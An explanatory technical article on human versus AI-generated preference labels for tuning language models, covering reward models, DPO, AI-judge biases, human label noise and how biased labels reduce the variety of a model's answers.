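# Human and AI-Generated Preference Data: How AI Feedback Narrows a Model, and How to Combine the Two

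## How preference data trains a model, and where AI labels enter

Preference data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks the better answer. Developers tune language models on large collections of these pairs, usually after the models have learned to predict text and follow instructions. The tuning shapes qualities that nobody can check with a formula, such as tone, clarity and tact. When people supply the labels, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic had a language model choose between answers according to written principles, as part of its method Constitutional AI. When a model supplies the labels, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

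AI labels are now routine, in large part because they are cheaper than human ones. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) estimates that one piece of human preference data costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a model's judgment costs less than a cent. Most of the popular datasets for direct tuning on preference pairs now use ratings from a strong model. The leading companies still use human labels, however, and Lambert reports that they regard these labels as a competitive advantage.

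AI labels are cheaper than human labels, but they can be a poor substitute in two ways that are easy to confuse. An AI label may favor a different answer from the one most people prefer. Or it may match the majority but not show how evenly people were split, so a model tuned on it follows the majority's preference as though everyone shared it.

### From one pair to a tuned model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on answers from many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 said that, as of its last update, the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The label marks GPT-4's answer as better.

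The label records only which answer won. That answer may have won because it was correct, longer, or more cautious, and only other pairs can show which reason applied. Some collection forms also ask how much better one answer is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that its researchers reduced each rating to a simple choice between the two answers before training.

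From many such pairs the developer trains a reward model. This is a language model with its final layer, the one that predicts the next word, swapped for a layer that outputs a single number. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, the reward. The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

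Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, r(x, A) is the reward for answer A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If GPT-4's answer scores one point higher than the other answer, its chance is 73%, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is near zero when the chosen answer already scores far higher and grows as the rejected answer's score rises above the chosen one's.

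This formula depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding ten points to every answer's reward changes no probability, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can determine only relative rewards. They cannot show whether both answers were good or both were poor.

The last step changes the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake this tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that moves far enough will end up among answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and penalise the policy for straying from it. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts, is

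average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an answer drawn from the policy, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y after prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own answers; it is zero when the two models agree on every probability and grows as they part. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets the price of straying. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since the policy might otherwise settle on single high-reward answers.

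The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy, π*, multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Moving the reward inside the logarithm shows why this policy is best, because the objective becomes a constant minus β times the divergence between π and the right-hand side above. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals the right-hand side.

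The choice of β strongly affects the result. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either answer about South Africa, and the rewards differ by one point. The tuned model is then 2.7 times as likely to give the better answer as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. The formula only reweights the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability under that model still has zero probability after tuning, whatever its reward. Summing over all possible answers to get Z(x) takes far too much computation, so developers approximate the solution by reinforcement learning, often with proximal policy optimization.

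Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same solution but solves it for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x). The Z(x) term cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training widens the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers, relative to the reference model.

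None of these formulas contains a term for who gave the label. A developer can replace every human label with an AI label and run the same code, so any difference in the tuned model comes from the data.

### What a person or a model can supply

"Synthetic preference data" can mean several things, because a model can supply any part of a preference dataset: the prompts, the candidate answers, the labels and, in some datasets, written principles for choosing between answers. In the South African example, a person chose between two answers that models had written. This division of work is common even in data called human preference data.

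| Pairs | Source of the two answers | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Various language models | A person's choice |
| UltraFeedback | Various language models | Ratings by a strong language model |
| Constitutional AI | An earlier RLHF dataset | A model's choice, guided by a principle that people wrote |
| Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 | Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B | A fixed rule: the larger model's answer wins |
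| Instruction-following pairs | One model, prompted with and without an extra instruction | A fixed rule: the answer written under the instruction wins |

A language model that compares or scores answers, as in UltraFeedback and Constitutional AI, is an AI judge. The pairs with Qwen answers need no judge. The research institute Ai2 built its Olmo 3 family of open models using delta learning, the idea that the gap in quality between two answers matters more to training than exactly which models wrote them. Ai2 assumed that a model with 32 billion parameters gives better answers than one with 0.6 billion. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, count about 200,000 delta-learning pairs for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering. The version that answers directly had about 260,000 pairs. Ai2 added some pairs judged by a GPT model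 for this version, so its training set mixes labels assigned by a rule with labels from an AI judge.

Models also generate prompts, often from a few seed examples. At first, people wrote the principles, as they did for Constitutional AI. In newer recipes, models write these too, as rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a single prompt. Lambert reprints one instruction for a model to write 7 to 20 weighted criteria per science question, with negative weights for common mistakes.

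A study of "synthetic data" may change only the labels and keep the answers fixed, or it may change both. A finding that synthetic data is as good as human data therefore means something different in each case.

### Noise and bias

Noise is error that varies at random and averages out over many labels. Suppose tired labellers each click the wrong answer 20% of the time, independently of one another. The majority of three labels is then wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of nine about 2%. A reward model trained on many similar pairs averages out noise in much the same way, without an explicit vote.

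Bias is error in a consistent direction. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer whenever two answers are about equally good. Asking it to label the same pair nine times produces the same label each time, and training on a million more pairs it has labeled will only strengthen the reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. The rule is rough, because human labels carry biases too. The same textbook warns of several, such as preferring answers that flatter the labeler or repeat the labeler's own opinions, and a model tuned on the labels picks these up as readily as it picks up an AI judge's habits.

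Disagreement between people belongs under neither heading, though it is often treated as noise. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from ChatGPT, and asks which is better. If 60 readers in 100 chose the first poem, the other 40 wouldn't be wrong. But in a dataset with one label per pair, their choices look the same as misclicks, and a majority vote removes both. A soft label would keep the split by recording the 60% itself.

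### Three meanings of "narrow"

People who complain that AI feedback narrows a model may mean the labels, the candidate answers, or the trained model.

Labels are narrow when they represent few people's tastes. Such labels can come from a small team of contractors with a shared background, or from one AI judge that applies the same standard to every pair. Lambert lists who does the labelling among the field's open questions, and in his textbook he adds the question of the minimum number of people needed to represent a given population. Professional workforces supply the data for the most popular models, and it is unclear how well their choices apply to everyone else.

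Candidate answers cover a narrow range when they come from few models. Two Qwen 3 models of different sizes wrote the answers in the delta-learning pairs. If neither model produces a kind of answer that many readers would have liked, even a representative panel of labellers could not choose it.

A policy is narrow when its answers to the same prompt resemble one another. For example, a narrow policy asked sixteen times for a poem about a goldfish will write nearly the same poem each time.

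These conditions can occur separately. Thousands of people from every continent might label pairs that a single model wrote, or one person who likes surprising answers might supply all the labels for a policy whose answers vary widely. The variety of a model's answers therefore doesn't prove whether its labels came from many people or few.

### How researchers measure variety

Researchers usually sample several answers from the policy and compute how different they are. The result depends a good deal on how they define a difference.

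The simplest measure divides the number of distinct word sequences of a given length by the total number of such sequences in the answers. Long texts repeat themselves more, so an adjusted version divides instead by the number of distinct sequences expected in a randomly drawn text of the same length. Karouzos and colleagues average this version over sequences of one to five tokens (words or pieces of words). Both versions measure only wording, so they treat "Cyril Ramaphosa is the president" and "The office belongs to Ramaphosa" as almost entirely different, although the two sentences give the same information.

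Embedding similarity comes closer to measuring content. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The measure is the average distance between pairs of answers, which is zero when all the answers have the same embedding. A related method uses a classifier to estimate whether one answer follows from another or contradicts it, which can detect when two answers on the same subject take different positions.

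Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed from ecology the idea of an effective number of species. For n answers, the researcher fills an n × n table with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical, and divides the table by n. Its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ are then never negative and add up to one, like probabilities, and the score is

Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

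The Vendi score is 1 when all n answers are identical and n when no two have anything in common. Two answers with similarity 0.5 score about 1.75, and two with similarity 0.9 score about 1.2. The score separates high levels of variety more clearly than a plain average does. If a large sample divides evenly into two, four or eight wholly different kinds of answer, the Vendi score is 2, 4 or 8, while the average dissimilarity rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.88. The score still depends on the similarity measure used. Karouzos and colleagues compute their Vendi score and average distance from the same embeddings, and they warn that agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. None of these measures captures whether the answers make sense, so varied gibberish can also score high. Friedman and Dieng recommend using a separate measure of quality alongside the Vendi score.

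Measured variety also depends on which answers are compared. In slides for the ICLR machine-learning conference, Kirk and Mediratta distinguish variety within one prompt, computed over several answers to the same request, from variety across prompts, computed over answers to different requests. A model that writes a distinctive poem for every subject, but the same goldfish poem each time someone asks for one, has high variety across prompts and low variety within them. Another model might phrase its goldfish poems in many ways but give every reply, on any subject, the same cheerful opening and the same closing offer of help. Only a comparison across prompts would show this repetition. Someone who asks a question once will not notice a lack of variety within the prompt, even though a thousand people who ask the same question will all get the same reply.

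## How an AI judge's labels differ from people's

To get an AI label, a developer gives the judge a user's question, two answers, and instructions on what makes an answer better. The instructions may be one sentence or a page of criteria with examples. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) used a common version of this procedure in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They named the answers A and B and asked the judge to write an explanation, then "A", "B", or "C" for a tie.

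A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability. At the point where the letter is due, the researchers can therefore read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, and not only the letter that the model prints. (Some developers number the answers and read "1" and "2".) They rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to one:

score for A = p("A") / ( p("A") + p("B") )

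Suppose GPT-4's answer about the South African president comes first, and the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.30, with the rest going to other tokens. GPT-4's answer scores 0.60 out of 0.90, or 67%. When the developer swaps the two answers and asks again, each letter gets 0.45, so the score is 50%. The average of the two runs, 58%, is the soft label. A developer who needs a single choice records a win for GPT-4's answer.

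The swap is a remedy for position bias, a judge's tendency to choose an answer because of its place in the prompt. Averaging the two orders shows which answer the judge prefers but understates how strongly. Suppose that, without position bias, the judge would give GPT-4's answer 73%, a lead of one point in the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the answer shown first gets a bonus of two points. GPT-4's answer then scores 95% in first place and 27% in second, for an average of 61% instead of 73%. A soft label near 50% can therefore mean that the answers were close or that their order mostly determined the judge's choices.

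Having the judge write out its reasoning first also affects the soft label. Once the judge has written that the first answer is more accurate, the next letter is nearly certain to be A, even if a second attempt at the explanation would have favored the second answer. With or without an explanation, the soft label is the probability of a token, so a developer would have to check it against the votes of many readers before treating 60% as a forecast that 60 readers in 100 would choose the first answer.

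### What random error costs

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the damage from wrong labels using a model of 770 million parameters, tiny by present standards. They trained a larger model on human preference pairs and treated its scores as the truth. The small model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these into four pairs. They labeled each pair by the larger model's scores, deliberately making a chosen share of the labels wrong. After tuning the small model on these pairs with DPO, they counted how often the larger model scored the tuned model's answer above the starting model's.

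The damage from added noise depended heavily on how much there already was. Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but it did harm at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Raising β, the penalty for diverging from the reference model, did not reduce the damage, but discarding pairs with low-confidence labels helped against some types of noise.

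Gao and colleagues introduced errors in three ways: flipping labels at random, making mistakes more likely on close pairs, and adding random amounts to the larger model's scores. At the same noise rate, all three did similar harm. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a single-author preprint, found instead that the harm depends heavily on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons, after swapping the labels on 30% of the pairs. The reward models kept most of their signal when the swapped pairs were those with the clearest winners, but almost none when they were the closest pairs.

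These results are compatible because they involve different kinds of error. Gao and colleagues' method labels close pairs almost at random, so similar pairs pull the model in both directions and partly cancel. Wu reversed the labels on all the closest pairs, which made the errors a consistent bias that could not cancel.

Developers may not notice either kind of damage. In Wu's experiment, swapping a random 10% of labels lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy at picking the better answer by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the rewards for chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger. That gap matters because tuning responds to the size of a reward difference as well as its sign.

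### Length, familiarity and self-preference

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't reduce length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position. Developers can limit the length of the answers or correct for it statistically, as in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to compare models. But many other surface features can also sway a judge, and developers can correct only for those that someone has thought to measure.

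Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. Wataoka and colleagues looked for it in 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They used eight of the models as judges. When people had preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people had preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of the eight. Three of the models had a negative difference, meaning they tended to underrate their own answers.

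An ordinary agreement rate would have hidden this. The counts behind those percentages show that GPT-4 agreed with people on 88.0% of the pairs that included one of its own answers. A judge that always chose GPT-4's answer would have agreed with them on 87.6%, because people usually preferred that answer.

The 0.52 may still exaggerate the favoritism. If a perfectly fair judge always found the better answer, its own answers were better in 95% of pairs, and voters made random mistakes 10% of the time, most votes against its answers would be mistakes. The judge would be right to reject those, but the same measure would give it a self-preference of 0.67. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes a different measure, which uses three other language models as the standard of quality. This avoids mistaken human votes but may introduce biases the models share. In the paper's experiments, both the style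 of the answers and the data used to tune the judge affected its self-preference.

Wataoka and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't require the judge to recognize its own work. They computed each answer's perplexity, which measures how predictable a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 10 means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers could not obtain GPT-4's token probabilities, so they used six open models. Four of them favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most of the six, it made no difference whether the judge had written that answer itself. A model's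 own text is usually predictable to it, so a preference for predictable text will look like self-preference. The researchers later tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also responded to perplexity more than people did.

This explanation matters for preference data because many pairs contain no answer written by the judge. Removing the judge's own answers from a dataset would eliminate self-preference in the narrow sense, but it would not reduce the judge's bias toward familiar text.

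### Preference leakage

Another model's answers can also share a judge's own habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which a generator model writes training answers, a student model learns from them, and a judge model evaluates the student. The generator and the judge may be the same model or belong to the same family, or developers may have trained one on the other's outputs or fine-tuned it from the other. The judge may then reward phrasing and formatting that the student picked up from the generator.

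To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model, called a student, on each set of answers. They then compared the students two at a time, using the two models that had written their training answers as judges. If GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gave that student 40%, the average would be 50%, and GPT-4o's figure would be 20% higher than that average. The preference leakage score is the average of this percentage difference for the two students.

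| Generators, also acting as judges | Score with Mistral-7B students | Score with Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini, but the other two judges may also be biased, because the score measures only differences between judges. If GPT-4o and Llama share a preference that most people lack, each will overrate both students, and their score will stay near zero. The calculation also uses no human votes, so it can't show which judge agreed more with readers.

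The students in this experiment learned from the generators' answers, not their labels, so the experiment is direct evidence about using AI judges to evaluate models but only indirect evidence about AI preference labels. The most obvious danger for labels arises when a model related to the judge wrote one answer in a pair and an unrelated model wrote the other. Mixing in other data helps somewhat, since leakage fell as Li and colleagues replaced more of the generator's answers with human writing or answers from a range of models.

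### When the judge agrees with itself and readers don't agree with each other

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how much disagreement an AI judge can remove. The paper compares short stories by models with and without special training in step-by-step reasoning. Seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of stories, each pair written from the same premise. GPT-5 and GPT-4o wrote the stories in 40 pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote those in the other 20. For each pair, the readers chose the better story overall and on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement.

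The AI judge combined several language models and scored each story separately on the five qualities. It gave the reasoning model's story the higher average in 59 of the 60 pairs, or 98.3%. Readers chose the reasoning model's story in 55.2% of their votes, and individual readers ranged from 36.7% to 80%. Readers slightly preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o but slightly disfavored DeepSeek-R1, which the judge chose in 19 of its 20 pairs.

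The researchers had chosen this judge because its scores matched average human ratings fairly well on an older set of stories, with a correlation of 0.644. On the new stories, the judge agreed with the readers 64.9% of the time on average, but only 30% of the time on overall preference in the DeepSeek pairs. Given how often the readers chose R1, the 30% is too low to have come from counting individual votes, so the judge's choices were presumably compared with the majority choice in each pair. The 64.9% therefore should not be compared with the readers' 53.9% agreement with one another.

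Familiarity doesn't explain the judge's preference well, because the reasoning models' stories were less predictable than the others to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the judge. The judge tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5 writes shorter sentences than GPT-4o, but sentence length hardly differed between the two DeepSeek models. The judge may be responding to some other surface feature, or to a real quality that these seven readers didn't value.

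The readers may also have been mostly guessing, since they had to pick a winner even when they had no preference. But all seven agreed on three pairs, in both directions, and each reader's overall choices tended to follow particular qualities, which varied from reader to reader. The link between choices and qualities is weaker evidence against guessing than it appears, because someone who has already settled on a favorite may rate it higher on everything else. Seven students from one university also can't show how opinion divides among readers in general.

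An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other because its labels leave out their disagreement. Suppose a share p of readers, more than half, prefers the first answer. Two readers picked at random make the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random reader with probability p. The judge's agreement rate is higher by (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive for every p between one half and one. At p = 0.6, two readers agree 52% of the time and the judge agrees with a reader 60% of the time, but the judge's labels don't show that 40% of readers preferred the other answer.

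*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a company study, reports this pattern among business experts. In the study, 47 experts ranked answers from six leading models to 413 questions about running European companies, with two experts for each answer. Different experts' rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.34. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so, ignoring ties, two experts agreed on about 67% of pairs. An AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, had a correlation of 0.47 with individual experts, or about 74% agreement.

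The judge nonetheless exaggerated the differences between the models. On a five-point scale, the experts' average scores ranged from 3.04 for the weakest model to 4.14 for the strongest, while the judge's ranged from 2.72 to 4.54. Arnal and colleagues attribute the judge's higher correlation to this wider spread. Ranking the same models highest on question after question would raise a correlation between rankings, for the same reason that siding with the majority does, but a wider spread alone would not.

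### Where annotators disagree most

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected far more opinions on each answer. They used 50 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked, such as a request for a metaphor about time. For each request, they gathered 25 ratings of each of 15 answers and 25 comparisons of each of ten pairs of answers. They then checked how closely the average human rating followed the scores from six reward models and four AI judges, and the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to each answer.

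All of these scores followed human ratings less closely on the answers that annotators disagreed about most, and among answers that people rated about equally good. Jiang and colleagues worry that a reward model may give quite different scores to two answers that people like equally well, and that the policy will then learn to produce one and avoid the other. A small β magnifies the effect of a difference in reward, even a spurious one.

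Some of the drop in correlation would occur even if the judges were no worse on these answers. A correlation depends on how much the answers differ in quality, and these were chosen to be similar. Suppose a judge's score is the average human rating plus random error, and the two correlate at 0.7. Among answers whose human ratings have half the standard deviation, with the judge's errors unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.44. Contested answers may have a similar problem, because their average ratings tend to land near the middle of the scale. Correlating a second group of annotators' ratings with the first group's would show how much of the drop comes from the judges.

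The comparison also uses only average ratings, so it tests whether a judge can predict the average when people disagree, which is easier than reporting that they disagree. A judge could match every average and still fail to distinguish an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that half the readers love and half dislike.

### How reliable human labels are

People disagree partly because their tastes differ and partly because each person's answers change over time. Asking the same person twice helps separate these causes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of scores in PRISM that the same annotator had given to nearly identical items. In 136 of 683 cases (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

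Forty-four of these cases involved exactly the same prompt and answer. One annotator gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as responses that reflected no real preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences that the annotator formed on the spot, based on whatever seemed important at the time. For instance, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem either balanced or evasive. The 44 cases were selected because their scores were inconsistent, so these proportions describe the ways human labels fail but can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

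The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Some prompts ask for the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of cases the same annotator's ratings of two such prompts differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards and 0 to a rewording of it.

In PluriHarms, these errors lowered ratings more often than they raised them, so they weren't pure noise. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. That figure is for ratings of prompts, so it doesn't mean the same share of preference labels would change in an ordinary dataset.

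It also doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Part of the link between consistency and severity could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything 95 has less room to be inconsistent than someone whose ratings sit near 50. Filtering would then favor severe annotators over lenient ones who are just as thoughtful, which would narrow the range of views in the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid it by recruiting people with different traits.

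Annotators may also disagree because they define a term differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Consistency checks miss this because each annotator can apply their own definition consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such cases call for clearer instructions, whereas a real difference in values might call for a model that adapts to different users.

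Wu tested how firmly people hold the preferences they report. Fifty online workers compared pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and then explained their choices. In four trials per worker, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The workers failed to object in 91% of these trials, and many wrote reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. But the switch came after the original choice, so they may have chosen sensibly and then forgotten the wording of two unfamiliar texts. More worrying, the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with its annotators only 63% of the time.

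AI judges did better in a similar test, though not under every condition. Wu told fifteen of them that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, and nine accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time. Some judges relied on their original explanation, which was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when it had given only a letter, without an explanation. Nearly all of the judges changed their choices under open pressure, at a median rate of 91.4%. Ordinary labelling applies no such pressure, so these failures matter mainly where a developer has judges debate or review one another's verdicts.

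### Are human labels noisy and AI labels biased?

As a rough rule of thumb, human labels are noisier and AI labels more biased, so collecting repeated labels helps more with people than with an AI judge. Suppose human labels are wrong 30% of the time, independently of one another, and an AI judge is wrong on the same 20% of pairs every time. One AI label is then right 80% of the time, compared with 70% for one human label and 78% for a majority vote of three. A majority vote of five human labels is right 84% of the time and a vote of nine is right 90% of the time, while repeated labels from the same AI judge stay at 80%.

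Published error rates for single labels are not much higher for people than for AI judges. Gao and colleagues collected estimates from earlier work. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, 19 to 37% of crowd workers' labels were wrong, compared with 15 to 34% of AI labels. For summaries, they took a figure of 22% from Google's study of RLAIF. These percentages count every departure from a reference label as an error, so they include honest differences of opinion as well as noise and bias.

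Using several AI judges could cancel some of their biases if the judges lean in different directions. *UDA* (2025), a paper on correcting the biases of AI judges, reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, relative to how other judges rated the same answers. But in the study of short stories, each of the five versions of the judge favored the reasoning models in about 87 to 99% of the comparisons that produced a winner, so averaging their judgments would have changed little.

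Human errors don't always average out either. In PluriHarms, for example, the inconsistent annotators leaned toward leniency. Even random errors can bias a reward model. As Wu randomly swapped more of the labels in HH-RLHF, the reward model relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, when the labels no longer contained any information about quality.

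Collecting repeated labels for the same comparison helps only when there is a right answer. If 60% of readers prefer the first of two poems, a majority of nine labels will favor it 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 labels will favor it about 98% of the time. The extra labels make the verdict more certain, even though 40% of readers still prefer the second poem.

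## How such labels make a model's answers more alike

Suppose 60 readers in 100 prefer a funny poem about a goldfish to a sad one. A model tuned on their labels might write the funny poem 60% of the time, or it might write it almost every time. The exact solution to the tuning problem shows what decides this. Dividing the solution for one poem by the solution for the other removes Z(x) and leaves

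π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π₀(A) / π₀(B) ] · exp( ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β )

The left side is how many times more likely the tuned model is to give answer A than answer B. It equals the same ratio in the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap. A modest change in the labels can therefore change the answers a lot. The worked examples below assume that tuning reaches this exact solution, which real training only approximates.

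### Labels that hide disagreement

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a split of opinion into a reward gap. If 60% of readers prefer the funny poem, the gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If an AI judge chooses the funny poem in 95% of such comparisons, a reward model trained on its labels would have a gap of ln(95/5), or about 2.94. Both sets of labels favor the same poem, so checking only which poem wins would not reveal the difference.

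Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either poem, and β = 0.5. Dividing the gap by 0.5 doubles it, which squares the odds. The human labels give odds of 1.5² = 2.25, so a model tuned on them writes the funny poem 69% of the time and the sad one 31%. The AI judge's labels give odds of 19² = 361, so a model tuned on those writes the funny poem 99.7% of the time and the sad one 0.3%.

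A judge that chose the funny poem every time would do even more damage. With such labels, the reward model's loss keeps falling as the gap between the poems' rewards widens, so no finite gap fits best. Only the end of training or the influence of other pairs limits the gap.

Human labels also hide disagreement if the developer replaces them with a majority vote. With nine readers per pair, the funny poem wins 73% of the majority votes, and the tuned model writes it 88% of the time. Random mistakes exaggerate disagreement instead. If readers click the wrong poem 20% of the time, the 60/40 split looks like 56/44, and the tuned model's split is 62/38. Mistakes are a poor way to preserve variety because they also preserve bad answers. An answer that every reader rejects would still win 20% of its comparisons and make up 6% of the tuned model's output.

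### Labels that reward familiar text

Labels can also narrow a model when nobody disagrees, if the people or judges who supply them lean toward familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this lean typicality bias and model it by splitting the reward in two:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x)

Here q is the true quality of the answer, and α measures how strongly the labels favor text that the reference model finds likely. Substituting this reward into the exact solution turns the second term into a power of π₀:

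π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp( q(x, y) / β ),  with γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", with the probabilities rescaled to add up to one. If α is zero, γ is 1 and only quality changes the proportions. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which raises the shares of answers that were already common and lowers the shares of rare ones.

Suppose the reference model produces three equally good jokes about coffee 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α equals β, then γ = 2. The squares of the three shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and rescaling them gives 66%, 24% and 11%. The chance that two users get the same joke rises from 38% to 50%, although no rater thought any joke better than another.

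The exponent applies to each exact text, not to each idea, which favors stock phrases. Suppose the reference model produces one pun 20% of the time, always in the same words, and a joke about being tired 50% of the time, in ten equally likely wordings. (The remaining 30% is divided among so many jokes that their total weight after squaring is negligible.) At γ = 2, the pun's weight is 0.2² = 0.04, and the ten tiredness jokes have a combined weight of 10 × 0.05² = 0.025. The pun now makes up 62% of the jokes, although tiredness jokes were more than twice as common in the reference model.

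### How strong is the evidence for typicality bias?

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, they checked whether raters found the more predictable answer more helpful. They measured predictability with two base models, which are trained only to predict text. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other in its pair had 42 to 47% higher odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

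The 0.57 can't go directly into the formula for γ, because the researchers used the average log-probability per token and the formula needs the total for the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the total is 100 times the average, so the corresponding α would be about 0.0057. The bias can still do harm, because totals for whole answers can differ by dozens of points. The odds are easier to interpret. Odds that are 42% higher correspond to a reward advantage of 0.35, which at β = 0.1 makes the tuned model's odds of giving the more predictable answer 33 times higher than without the bias.

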